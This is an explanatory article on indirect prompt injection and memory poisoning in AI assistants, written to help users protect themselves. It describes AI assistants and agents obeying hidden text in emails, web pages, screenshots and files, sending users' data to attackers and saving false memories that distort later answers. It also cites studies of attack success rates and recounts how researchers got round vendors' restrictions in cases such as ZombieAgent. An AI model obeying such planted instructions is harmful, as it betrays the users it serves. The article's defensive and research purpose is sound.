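# What users can do against prompt injection in AI assistants, and why it protects them only partly

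## How injected instructions reach an assistant and what the user controls

Prompt injection is an attack on AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone other than the user writes text that the assistant reads and acts on as if the user had given the order. This planted text is called an *injected instruction*. In the *indirect* form of the attack, the attacker puts the text in a web page, an email, a shared file or a product review, and an assistant reads it during an ordinary task. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly and needs no access to the user's account.

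The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described and named the indirect kind. One of its demonstrations used Bing Chat, an assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser that answered questions about the page on screen. The researchers hid invisible text in a page. Bing Chat read it and began trying to get the user to reveal their name and to pass it to the attacker through a trick link, as Willison recounted in *Prompt injection* (2023). Many assistants now work as *agents*, which click, buy, send and run commands, and a successful injection can turn any of these abilities against the user.

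Makers train their models to resist injected instructions, and they scan incoming material for them. These *provider-side defences* stop many attacks, but nobody claims they stop all of them. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. The remaining attacks are left to *user-side precautions*, the things a person can do without changing the model or the product.

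### One stream of text

A language model bases its answer on its *context*, which is all the text it is given. The context includes the user's request, the earlier turns of the conversation, the maker's standing instructions, and every file, page or search result that the assistant has fetched. Software joins these pieces into one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model writes its answer by repeatedly computing a likely next token. This computation doesn't handle instructions separately from other text.

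Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never executes what came from the form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't be fixed this way because they have no internal distinction between instructions and data. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted helper that an outsider can talk into misusing its powers. David C thinks this confusion may never go away entirely, and advises reducing the likelihood of attacks and the damage they do.

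Makers use special markers to label which text in the context came from the user and which came from a tool such as a web search, and they train the model to follow instructions only from the user's text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise each passage's label from that activity alone. Then they gave the model a conversation with false labels, and the style of the text outweighed the label. Passages that were written like the model's own reasoning but labelled as the user's words registered as the model's reasoning, with an average probability of 85%.

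The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the percentages are dated, but the explanation does not depend on them. It also fits the conclusion of *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters, labels and written warnings are good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. A user's warning about planted instructions only adds more text to the same input.

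### From "summarise my new emails" to a stolen message

Suppose a user has linked an assistant to a mailbox through a *connector*, a standing link that lets the assistant read or act in another account. The user types "summarise my new emails". The assistant retrieves twelve messages, and their full text enters the context next to the request.

Suppose an assistant is reading twelve emails for a user. Eleven come from colleagues, and the twelfth comes from a stranger posing as a supplier. It contains a bland enquiry, followed by several lines of white text on a white background. A person opening the email would see only the enquiry, but the assistant receives all of the text. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an almost identical attack, in which the hidden lines tell the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside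 address before doing what the user asked.

If the model treats those lines as part of its task, it searches the mailbox again, this time for something the user never mentioned, and sends what it finds to the attacker. Then it writes the summary of the twelve messages. The summary may be accurate, so the user may read it without noticing anything wrong.

The attacker needed an email address and a guess that an assistant would read the inbox. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight mail and the agent shares bank statements. According to Gavish, an attack may even work without any direct input from the user, so avoiding risky requests does not necessarily keep a person safe.

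### Five steps, and the user's hold on each

The theft succeeded only because the assistant read the planted text, obeyed it, could reach something of value, and had a way to send it out, and because nobody noticed in time. An attacker who wants to cause damage rather than steal data needs the assistant to take a harmful action, such as making a payment or deleting files, instead of sending data out. Preventing any one of these five conditions defeats the attack, but users have much more influence over some than over others.

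Users choose which pages, files and mailboxes an assistant reads, and they can leave out material from strangers, but they cannot reliably inspect what they hand over by eye. James Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that only text-extracting software could see. Both assistants solved all six. A teacher proofreading the printed quiz would not have seen the sixth. Email poses a more basic difficulty, because the assistant's task is to read what other people have written.

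**Obeying.** The maker has most of the control over whether an assistant obeys an injected instruction. Anthropic reported an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, of about 1% for its browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5, a model that newer ones have since replaced. The attacker was an automated program with 100 tries in each test environment. Anthropic still called the remaining risk meaningful. An assistant may also obey even when it detects something suspicious. Howard's two assistants recognised that something about the document was peculiar but still solved the invisible problem.

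The user's wording can affect whether an assistant follows injected instructions. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, planted test instructions in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a web server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. Three Claude models found the text in October 2026 and by default did not act on it. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they followed the planted instructions in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are too few to establish a rate, and the firm that ran them sells agent security, but the user's request produced a large change in behaviour.

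**Reaching something of value.** Users have the most control at this point, because they decide which accounts to connect, which sites the agent can use while signed in, and what they paste into a conversation. Access that a task doesn't need can do harm in places the user wasn't thinking about. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) discusses a flaw that the browser company Brave found in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, a comment planted in the thread could lead Comet to start an account recovery and fetch the resulting code from the user's signed-in Gmail, even though the summary didn't require Gmail access. David C suggests assuming that an attacker can directly use any tool the assistant has.

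**Sending or acting.** An *outward channel* is any route by which data can reach an attacker. Some are obvious, like the power to send email, which a user can refuse to grant. Others are built into the product. Stolen text can be hidden in the address of a link that the user clicks or of an image that the assistant's window loads automatically. Few users could list their assistant's outward channels, and closing the less visible ones is largely the maker's job.

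Many agents show an approval prompt before a purchase or an outgoing email, and a user who reads it carefully can stop the attack. A theft that triggers no prompt may go unnoticed, because the user's main evidence of what happened is the assistant's own account, written by the same model that just followed the attacker's instructions.

### What theft requires, and what deception requires

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the danger of data theft to a combination of three capabilities:

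- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry data to the attacker

An assistant that has all three is open to theft, and removing any one of them closes the route. The rule is appealing because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists injected instructions. Willison assumes the model will obey them sooner or later, and he considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade by web security standards, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

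A single connector can supply the whole combination. A mailbox, for example, holds private data, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send messages. Willison's list of past cases includes ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and he notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that could send data out. That fix works within one company's product. When users combine tools from several sources, such as one that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, no single vendor sees the whole combination, so users have to check it themselves.

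The rule covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and has the power to act can still follow a stranger's instructions to delete files or spend money, even if it has no access to private data.

An attacker who only wants the user to believe something false doesn't need the assistant to have a connector, private data or a way to send data out, because the harm comes from the user believing the answer and acting on it. In OpenAI's example, an assistant helping a user find a flat recommends a poor listing because the listing contains planted text. A planted email can corrupt an inbox summary in the same way. In an early, harmless case, the academic Mark Riedl added a line of white text to his profile page asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Willison reports that Bing then described him as one.

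Hidden text can bias an assistant's judgement without containing any instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than nine in ten of those injections consisted only of data, such as lists of skills in type the same colour as the background. It is debatable whether this is prompt injection in the strict sense, since the text gives the model no instructions to follow. But the effect is much the same for a recruiter who relies on the ranking, and a precaution that looks only for suspicious commands will miss this kind of text.

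### How common planted instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the best count so far of instructions planted in web pages. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 known phrasings. They checked the matches partly by hand and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. They also searched two other sources specifically for such text, which brought the total to 15,387 instances.

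The largest group of these instances is meant to make AI systems produce garbage. Others forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted content, or serve as traps to reveal automated visitors. Site operators planted 78% of the instances themselves, and the main targets are programs that harvest web pages in bulk. About 1,500 instances are meant to promote a product, source or person, and these are the most likely to mislead someone asking an assistant for advice. Only 13 are meant to steal data, and 9 of those are only attempts to make the model reveal its maker's instructions. About 87% of all instances are invisible to human visitors.

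Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the real injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, while closed commercial models did so in 0.6%. In six cases, a model explicitly identified the injection and still followed it. Each run was a single summary with no tools attached, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would behave.

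Other scans had broadly similar results. Google also searched Common Crawl and found mainly pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions, and text meant to keep AI systems away, with a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. The number of attempts it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the size of the increase is unclear. Andrews read the headers of 217 million page responses from September 2026 and found injection attempts from 30 sites, 22 of which sent pranks.

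These numbers don't measure the risk to an inbox. Common Crawl contains no private email, no shared company documents and little social media, and a malicious site can show its planted text only to AI visitors. Khodayari's search also missed unfamiliar wordings, most other languages and text inside images, so the team presents its count as a lower bound. The résumé study gives some idea of how often people plant instructions when they expect a machine to read their text and have something to gain. Explicit orders alone appear in fewer than about one résumé in a thousand, but even that rate could be far above the open web's.

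In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant extent. But by July 2026 the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). For now a random web page is very unlikely to attack its reader's assistant. No public scan measures the separate risk from messages written for one particular person's assistant.

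### The advice users receive

OpenAI's November 2025 guidance makes four concrete recommendations. Users should give an agent access only to the data and logins the task needs, for instance by using logged-out mode for research that requires no account. They should review each confirmation carefully, including whether the information the agent is about to send is appropriate to share. They should watch the agent while it works on a sensitive site such as a bank. They should give it explicit instructions instead of broad ones, such as to review their mail and take whatever action is needed. The guidance also advises users to stay informed, but this does not stop an attack by itself.

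*Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026), an article for the security firm Malwarebytes, recommends being cautious with AI summaries of unfamiliar pages and documents. It also recommends keeping passwords, financial details and sensitive health or work information out of AI chats unless the user understands how the service will handle them. A less strict measure is to keep confidential material in a separate conversation, away from text written by strangers.

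| Precaution | Advised by | Step it is meant to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to what the task needs | OpenAI, Arntz | Reaching something of value |
| Keep sensitive details out of chats | Arntz | Reaching something of value |
| Give explicit, narrow instructions | OpenAI | Obeying |
| Review confirmations before approving | OpenAI | Sending or acting |
| Watch the agent on sensitive sites | OpenAI | Going unnoticed |
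| Treat summaries with caution | Arntz | Going unnoticed, when the aim is to mislead |

None of these measures keeps planted text out of the model's context. Only narrow instructions affect whether the model follows that text, and OpenAI says they make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Limiting access and withholding secrets take effect before the assistant starts work, and they hold even if the model follows the planted text completely. The other three depend on a person paying attention at the right moment, often during a task they delegated so they wouldn't have to pay attention.

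## Keeping confidential work in a separate conversation

People who want help with a contract or a medical letter have to show it to the assistant, but they can do so in a separate conversation from any in which it reads material from strangers. A new conversation starts without the earlier turns, so when the assistant reads a web page with a planted instruction, the contract is not in its context. This limits what an attacker can get by fooling the model, though the model is as easy to fool as before.

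### The same attack in one conversation and in two

Suppose a woman pastes her employment contract into a chat and asks whether the notice period is normal. She mentions that she plans to leave in the spring and that her employer doesn't know. Then she finds a page about notice periods on an unfamiliar site and asks the assistant, in the same chat, to summarise it. Hidden text on the page instructs the assistant to send the conversation so far to another site. If the assistant obeys and has an outward channel, the attacker can get:

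- the contract, including her salary and her employer's name
- her own remarks, including her plan to leave
- the assistant's answers, which may describe her position more bluntly than the contract does
- personal details that the product gives the model, such as her name and rough location
- anything the assistant can fetch with its tools, for instance from a connected mailbox

If she opens a new conversation for the web page, the model still reads the hidden text and follows it just as readily, but the contract, her remarks and the assistant's answers about them are no longer in the context. The attacker still gets her request for a summary, the personal details and whatever the tools can reach.

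There seems to be no published test that compares thefts with and without this precaution. The argument for it is that a model can't copy out text that is neither in its context nor within reach of its tools. How much protection a new conversation gives therefore depends on what the product lets the model reach from it.

### What Grok sent out

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a theft of this kind from Grok, xAI's assistant. A user asked Grok to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted instructions, which safety filters could not read. Grok decrypted them with its own code-running tool and treated the result as trustworthy. It then put the user's data into a web address and opened that address, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Grok did not ask for confirmation or show a warning.

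Adversa, a security company, told xAI about the attack on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and Adversa could still reproduce the theft on August 19. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) confirmed a day later that Grok was still leaking the data. The case shows that the theft worked on a live product, but not how reliably, because Adversa, which sells protection for AI agents, published no success rate for Grok.

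In the attack Adversa describes, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, along with all the prompts the user had typed in that conversation. Adversa's headline says that the attack leaks "chat histories", which could be taken to mean every chat the user has ever had, but the report describes only prompts from the one conversation. To show what could leak, Adversa's demonstration used a chat that also contained a private health summary.

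If a user had discussed their health in one chat and opened the page in a new one, this theft would not have exposed the health details. The new chat would not have protected their name, location or subscription tier, because Grok had those from the session itself. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, pointed to a similar problem in December 2024. At the time, Grok's standing instructions began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location, so even a new chat contained personal details that could be stolen.

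### What a new chat can still draw on

Many assistants now carry information from one chat to the next, so a chat that looks empty may still have access to details from earlier ones. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul, who built a website that got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Willison attributes the risk to an ordinary Claude chat's access to memories of the user's past conversations. Anthropic has since closed the route that Paul used to get the data out.

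The table draws on the makers' help pages about what a new chat can use: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *Use incognito chats*, and a March 2026 Google page about Personal Intelligence, an optional feature for US subscribers. Details vary by plan and region.

| Assistant | What an ordinary new chat may draw on | Closest thing to an empty start |
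|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files, connected apps | A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" |
| Claude | Memory (on by default on Free, Pro and Max plans); a search of past chats (on by default on paid plans) | An incognito chat, which can still see profile preferences |
| Gemini with Personal Intelligence | Past chats, the user's standing instructions, connected Google apps | A chat with Personal Intelligence turned off before the first message |

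These features rarely bring back a whole document. ChatGPT's memory doesn't retain every detail, and by default Claude's memory stores nothing about health, religion or politics. But if a user discussed a medical letter in an ordinary Claude chat, Claude can still find that chat by searching their history. Anthropic doesn't state whether Claude can search past chats from an incognito chat. A cautious user can turn off "Search and reference chats" in the settings.

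*Projects*, which are folders that group related chats and files, can separate work more firmly, though the rules differ between products. In Claude, each project has its own memory, and a search stays within the project where the user makes it. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that on most plans, a project with default memory can draw on chats outside it, and those chats can draw on the project. The "project-only" setting blocks both. Users have to select it for each project, and a change can take a few hours to take effect.

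Chats in the same project can refer to one another, even if the project has project-only memory. A user who discusses a contract in one chat and opens unknown web pages in another therefore gets little protection if both chats are in the same project.

The user needs to isolate only one of the two conversations. If the contract is in a project-only project or an incognito chat, later chats can't look it up. If the unknown page is in an unpersonalised temporary chat, that chat can't look back at anything, including documents the user has forgotten about. The second option is safer for someone with years of ordinary chats.

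Some ChatGPT features undo this separation. Moving a chat into a project gives it access to the project's files, so a conversation that has read a hostile page may gain access to a confidential contract. Branching a chat continues the existing conversation, so users still need to start a new one to keep confidential work separate. Users can also save an answer as a project source, and if the answer is based on an outside page, it may contain text that an attacker wrote. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which ChatGPT may then use in later conversations.

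### Open tabs

A new conversation with a browser assistant may already include a page. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* says a new chat shares the current tab by default, though users can turn this off. They can also add up to ten open tabs from any browser window. If one of these is a Google Doc, Gemini may read the whole document directly from the user's account, including parts that aren't on the screen.

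Android Authority found that Gemini in Chrome kept a separate conversation for each tab, but a single conversation could also read several tabs at once, which the reviewer used to compare laptops. If one of those tabs had held a contract and another a hostile page, both would have been in the same context.

Other browser assistants also work across tabs. Microsoft announced in *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026) that Copilot can reason across several open tabs and base its answers on the user's browsing history. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an assistant that works across every tab in its group, using the accounts the user is signed in to. Before asking any of these assistants about an unfamiliar page, the user should check which tabs the assistant can read and remove the confidential ones, because opening a new chat doesn't remove them.

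### Instructions that wait

The order of the two tasks doesn't matter. If the woman in the example had asked for the summary first and then pasted in her contract, the hidden text could still have been in the context alongside it.

A user on OpenAI's forum explains in *Understanding How ChatGPT Handles Context Across Conversations* that ChatGPT uses the messages in the current thread every time it answers, until the thread grows too long and older details drop out. An injected instruction can therefore remain in the thread with no visible effect until a condition it names is met, such as the user mentioning a bank. A normal-looking summary doesn't show that the rest of the conversation is safe.

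An early version of Grok 3 showed how such a condition can work. In February 2025 it seemed to search X, formerly Twitter, for relevant posts every time it answered. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, relayed a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer, who posted an instruction together with a made-up word. From then on, any question containing that word made Grok respond as Stelzer had specified. Grok found the instruction again by searching, whereas in a long conversation the instruction would already be in the context. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how often delayed instructions succeed within one conversation.

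Changing a setting partway through a conversation doesn't remove what the assistant has already read. Google warns that if a user turns off Personal Intelligence during a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat. Asking the assistant to forget a page doesn't delete it either. Once the assistant has read a stranger's text, the safest habit is to keep confidential material out of the rest of that conversation, even if nothing odd has happened.

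### Documents that are both private and untrusted

Separating conversations works best when the user can tell private material from untrusted material, but some documents are both. For example, the other side's lawyers may have drafted a confidential contract, and a job applicant wrote the résumé that a recruiter has to keep confidential. If such a document contains hidden instructions, opening it in its own conversation still puts them beside the information they are meant to steal or distort.

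A separate conversation still limits the damage if the user divides the work finely enough. If one chat holds draft contracts from five companies, an instruction planted in one draft can reach the other four. With a separate conversation for each company, the instruction can reach only the draft it came with and whatever the user has said about it, though that may include something damaging, such as the lowest price the user would accept.

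People also misjudge which material is untrusted, and most would think of a screenshot they took as their own material. Researchers at Brave showed that a screenshot can carry text too faint for a person to see, as Willison reported in October 2025. When a user gave such an image to Comet and asked who the author was, Comet followed the hidden instructions, looked up the user's email address and sent it to an outside site.

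An assistant can also bring in untrusted text that the user never chose. Strangers' posts could enter Grok 3's context without the user opening a web page. In a shared ChatGPT project, anyone with editing rights can add files, and a project owner can link a Slack channel where members can post anything. In 2025 the makers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, responded to one reported attack by advising users to connect it only to sources with trusted content. Willison thought this would be pretty difficult because planted instructions can reach a model in so many ways.

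### Tasks that need both kinds of material

Some tasks only make sense when private and outside material are together. Someone choosing a supplier has to compare the quotations with a confidential budget, and an assistant that answers customers' emails needs both the emails and the company's records. Several of the thefts that Willison has collected happened during work of this kind:

- **Email.** A user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarise recent messages. One message contained an injection, and the assistant sent out material from dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical information.
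- **Sales enquiries.** Attackers could plant text in an enquiry form used by customers of the software company Salesforce. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, it leaked the email addresses of other potential customers.
- **Software faults.** A support email automatically became a ticket in a company's fault-tracking system. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, it sometimes searched the company's code for a secret access key and sent it to an outside site.

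Security researchers demonstrated all three thefts, and Superhuman and Salesforce fixed the flaws the researchers had reported. A new conversation would not have prevented any of the three thefts, because the employee and the developer were each doing one task and the assistant fetched the private data itself.

As a partial solution, Adversa recommends that companies building agents split the work between two contexts. The first reads the untrusted content and has no tools or credentials. It passes only structured data, such as values in fixed fields, to the second, which has access to private material. A user can do something similar by hand. For example, they can ask for the prices and delivery dates from an unfamiliar supplier's page in one conversation, then type those values into the conversation that contains the budget. A price could still be wrong, but a number can't contain an instruction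 to send the budget somewhere.

Pasting in the first conversation's whole summary would be much riskier, because the model that wrote it had read the planted text and may have repeated it. Any repeated text would enter the second conversation as part of the user's own message. The manual method also takes time and only suits tasks that need a handful of facts. It wouldn't work for comparing two forty-page contracts clause by clause, because both documents have to be in the same context. The user's remaining protection is then to give that conversation as few tools and connected accounts as possible.

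## How memory carries an instruction into later conversations

An assistant's *memory* is the set of notes about a user that it carries from one chat to the next. An injected instruction can make the assistant write a false note, which can then affect later conversations even if the assistant never sees the original page or file in them. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*. It makes keeping conversations separate less effective, because a page the user opened in one chat can still influence confidential work in another.

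### Writing, retrieving and using a note

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an article about bookkeeping. The article contains a hidden instruction to remember that the user prefers a particular accounting program. The assistant saves this as a note and writes a normal summary. Three weeks later, in a new conversation, the user asks which program would suit a small shop. The assistant's software searches for relevant notes and adds this one to the model's context. The model recommends the program, just as it might if the user really had that preference.

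Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this process with three functions: W writes notes, R retrieves them and G generates the answer. Let M be the notes stored so far, and U what the user submits, including any document. After the conversation, the store is

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

which means the old notes plus anything W has added. When the user later makes a new request U′, the answer y is

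y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker controls only a document inside U. They can't read or edit the store, and they don't need to know what the later request will be. Their text still reaches the answer if W saves it, R retrieves it and G acts on it. The chance of all three happening is

end-to-end success = writing rate × retrieval rate × usage rate

The retrieval rate counts only notes the assistant saved, and the usage rate counts only notes it retrieved. A precaution that reduces any of these rates to zero stops the attack.

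### How often each step succeeds

The team measured these rates with 700 pairs, each made up of a document (such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code) and a false memory an attacker might want to plant. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances. In the other 200, it would change what an agent does, such as where it sends files.

The researchers had one language model propose attack wordings and another criticise the ones that failed, so the results apply to a well-prepared attacker. An older, cruder attack made GPT-5.5 save the false preference in only 4% of cases and never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 79% of cases.

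With the optimised attack, GPT-5.5 saved the false preference in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. The other four models fell between them. The gap was much wider for memories meant to influence an agent's actions, with 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Much of the difference comes from the product around the model. In a smaller test, the researchers swapped the makers' standing instructions, memory tools and ways of presenting documents. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 97% of cases in a ChatGPT-style set-up and 3% in a Claude-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 36% of cases in its own set-up and 77% in ChatGPT's. A maker can therefore change the risk a great deal without retraining the model.

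Whether the false preference was retrieved depended on what the user asked next. In the main test, a separate model chose which notes were relevant, and it retrieved the false preference for 90–95% of related requests and 3–8% of unrelated ones. For agent tasks, the figures were 94–98% for related requests and 13–18% for unrelated ones. Some products don't select among notes. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing every saved memory in the context, so a false preference saved there would always be retrieved.

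On related conversational requests, a retrieved memory changed GPT-5.4's answer 42% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 85% of the time. Memories that looked like helpful background worked best. The models often treated an invented health condition, religious practice or money problem as a real requirement and adapted their advice to it.

The researchers also followed the same cases through all three steps for five of the models. For GPT-5.5 and related conversational requests, the calculation is 100% × 95.0% × 61.1% = 58.0%. The other models ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%:

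| Model | Writing | Retrieval | Usage | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest false memories, but it used most of those it retrieved, so its result was close to GPT-5.5's. On agent tasks, however, the attack succeeded end to end against it in only 3% of related cases, compared with 60–66% for the other four models.

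When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, the attack succeeded end to end at most 1% of the time. This makes a poisoned memory hard to discover by accident. An assistant can answer questions about recipes and train times normally for weeks, then give a distorted answer on the subject the attacker targeted.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 documents on each of four live products. The false memory was saved in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini. They had chosen only attacks that had already worked in the lab, so these results show that the lab findings carry over to real products, but they are weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed. The live tests also covered only the writing step.

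### Warnings and filters

A maker can instruct its model not to save memories because a document says so. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences of this kind:

- **Short warning:** a passage in the standing instructions against updating memory from outside content unless the user confirms it
- **Optimised warning:** a longer passage that an automated process kept rewriting after seeing which attacks got through
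- **Markers:** labels around the document that mark it as untrusted, followed by a reminder
- **Short warning and markers:** both of these together

The table shows how often each model still saved a false memory in the 500 preference cases. The first number is for the original attack, and the second is for one the researchers adapted to the defences. "Never" means that neither attack succeeded in any case.

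| Model | No defence (original attack only) | Short warning | Optimised warning | Markers | Short warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8 / 93.2% | 0.0 / 2.6% | 69.6 / 84.0% | 16.0 / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 1.8 / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0 / 6.6% | Never | Never | Never |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | Never | Never | Never | 0.0 / 0.2% |
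| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4 / 96.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

The short warning stopped every attack on Gemini but made little difference to GPT-5.5. The optimised warning nearly eliminated the original attack on all six models, but the adapted attack still succeeded on Kimi in 64.6% of cases. These are provider-side defences, and the closest a user can come is to put a similar warning in their custom instructions. The study did not test this, but the results for the short warning suggest it would help a lot with some models and hardly at all with others.

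Training a model to resist outside instructions doesn't reliably keep false information out of its memory. Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, reported on an attack that plants a false memory in a personal agent with a single email. A model with such training still stored the false information in 49% of cases.

Filters have had mixed results. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used open-source filters on attacks that store an instruction in one session and trigger it in another. The filters caught at most 15% of the attacks when the text first arrived and at most 36% when it came back in the later session. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a language model that searched documents for planted instructions, including memory attacks. Users of ordinary chat products cannot easily check whether their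 assistant has such a filter.

### Finished tasks with the attacker's choice inside

A false memory can also change a decision inside a task that otherwise goes well. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expense report whose records name one company as the recipient of a reimbursement. In an earlier session, the agent imported a note with an instruction to name a different company in future summaries, and saved this as a standing rule. The note is gone by the time the user asks for a summary, but the agent still follows the rule and produces a complete summary with the wrong recipient.

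Their test has 288 cases of this kind, and in 192 of them the instruction comes from outside content. The researchers ran them three times on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models from 2025. In each case they showed the agent the malicious instruction, checked whether it had kept the rule, removed the original text and gave it a normal task in a new session. Where the agent had kept a rule from outside content, it adopted the attacker's choice in 59–76% of cases, depending on the combination of program and model. On average, in 55.7% of these episodes the agent adopted the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no visible anomaly, such as looping or contradicting itself.

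These rates count only cases in which the agent had already saved the rule. It did so in 75–92% of the outside-content cases, but the first task explicitly asked it to adopt a workflow convention, and it got a second chance if it didn't save the rule at first. An agent asked only for a summary has much less reason to save anything. The results are therefore better evidence of what a saved rule does than of how often an agent saves one during ordinary reading.

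Stored rules also faded slowly, so users can't count on ordinary use to clear a bad memory. In a separate test with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues put four unrelated sessions between planting the rule and the final task. Among cases where the agent had kept the rule, the share in which it adopted the rule fell from 70% to 60% with one model and from 62.5% to 50% with the other.

An image can also carry the instruction. The team placed one inside a seller's image on a test shopping page and later asked Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, to rank the products. The agent chose what the attacker wanted in 40% of cases, compared with 42.5% when the instruction was ordinary text and 2.5% when the image had no instruction.

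### Cases in real products

Researchers found the problem soon after ChatGPT got its memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed that a Google document or an uploaded image could make ChatGPT store false memories or delete existing ones. Web pages could also make it store memories, though less reliably. The main warning sign was a small "Memory updated" notice. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report, treating the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

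Four months later, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* showed a more harmful use. A web page planted a memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, and every answer, to an outside server, and this continued in all later chats. OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out in September 2024, but untrusted pages and documents could still write memories.

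OpenAI later added two restrictions. A chat that had used a connector could no longer use memory, and ChatGPT wouldn't open an attacker's web addresses from memory. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes how it got round both restrictions in 2025. The restriction on connectors worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A file that the user shared once could save a rule to memory telling ChatGPT to read the attacker's email in the user's mailbox for further instructions. ChatGPT then carried out those instructions before answering each new message, even in new chats.

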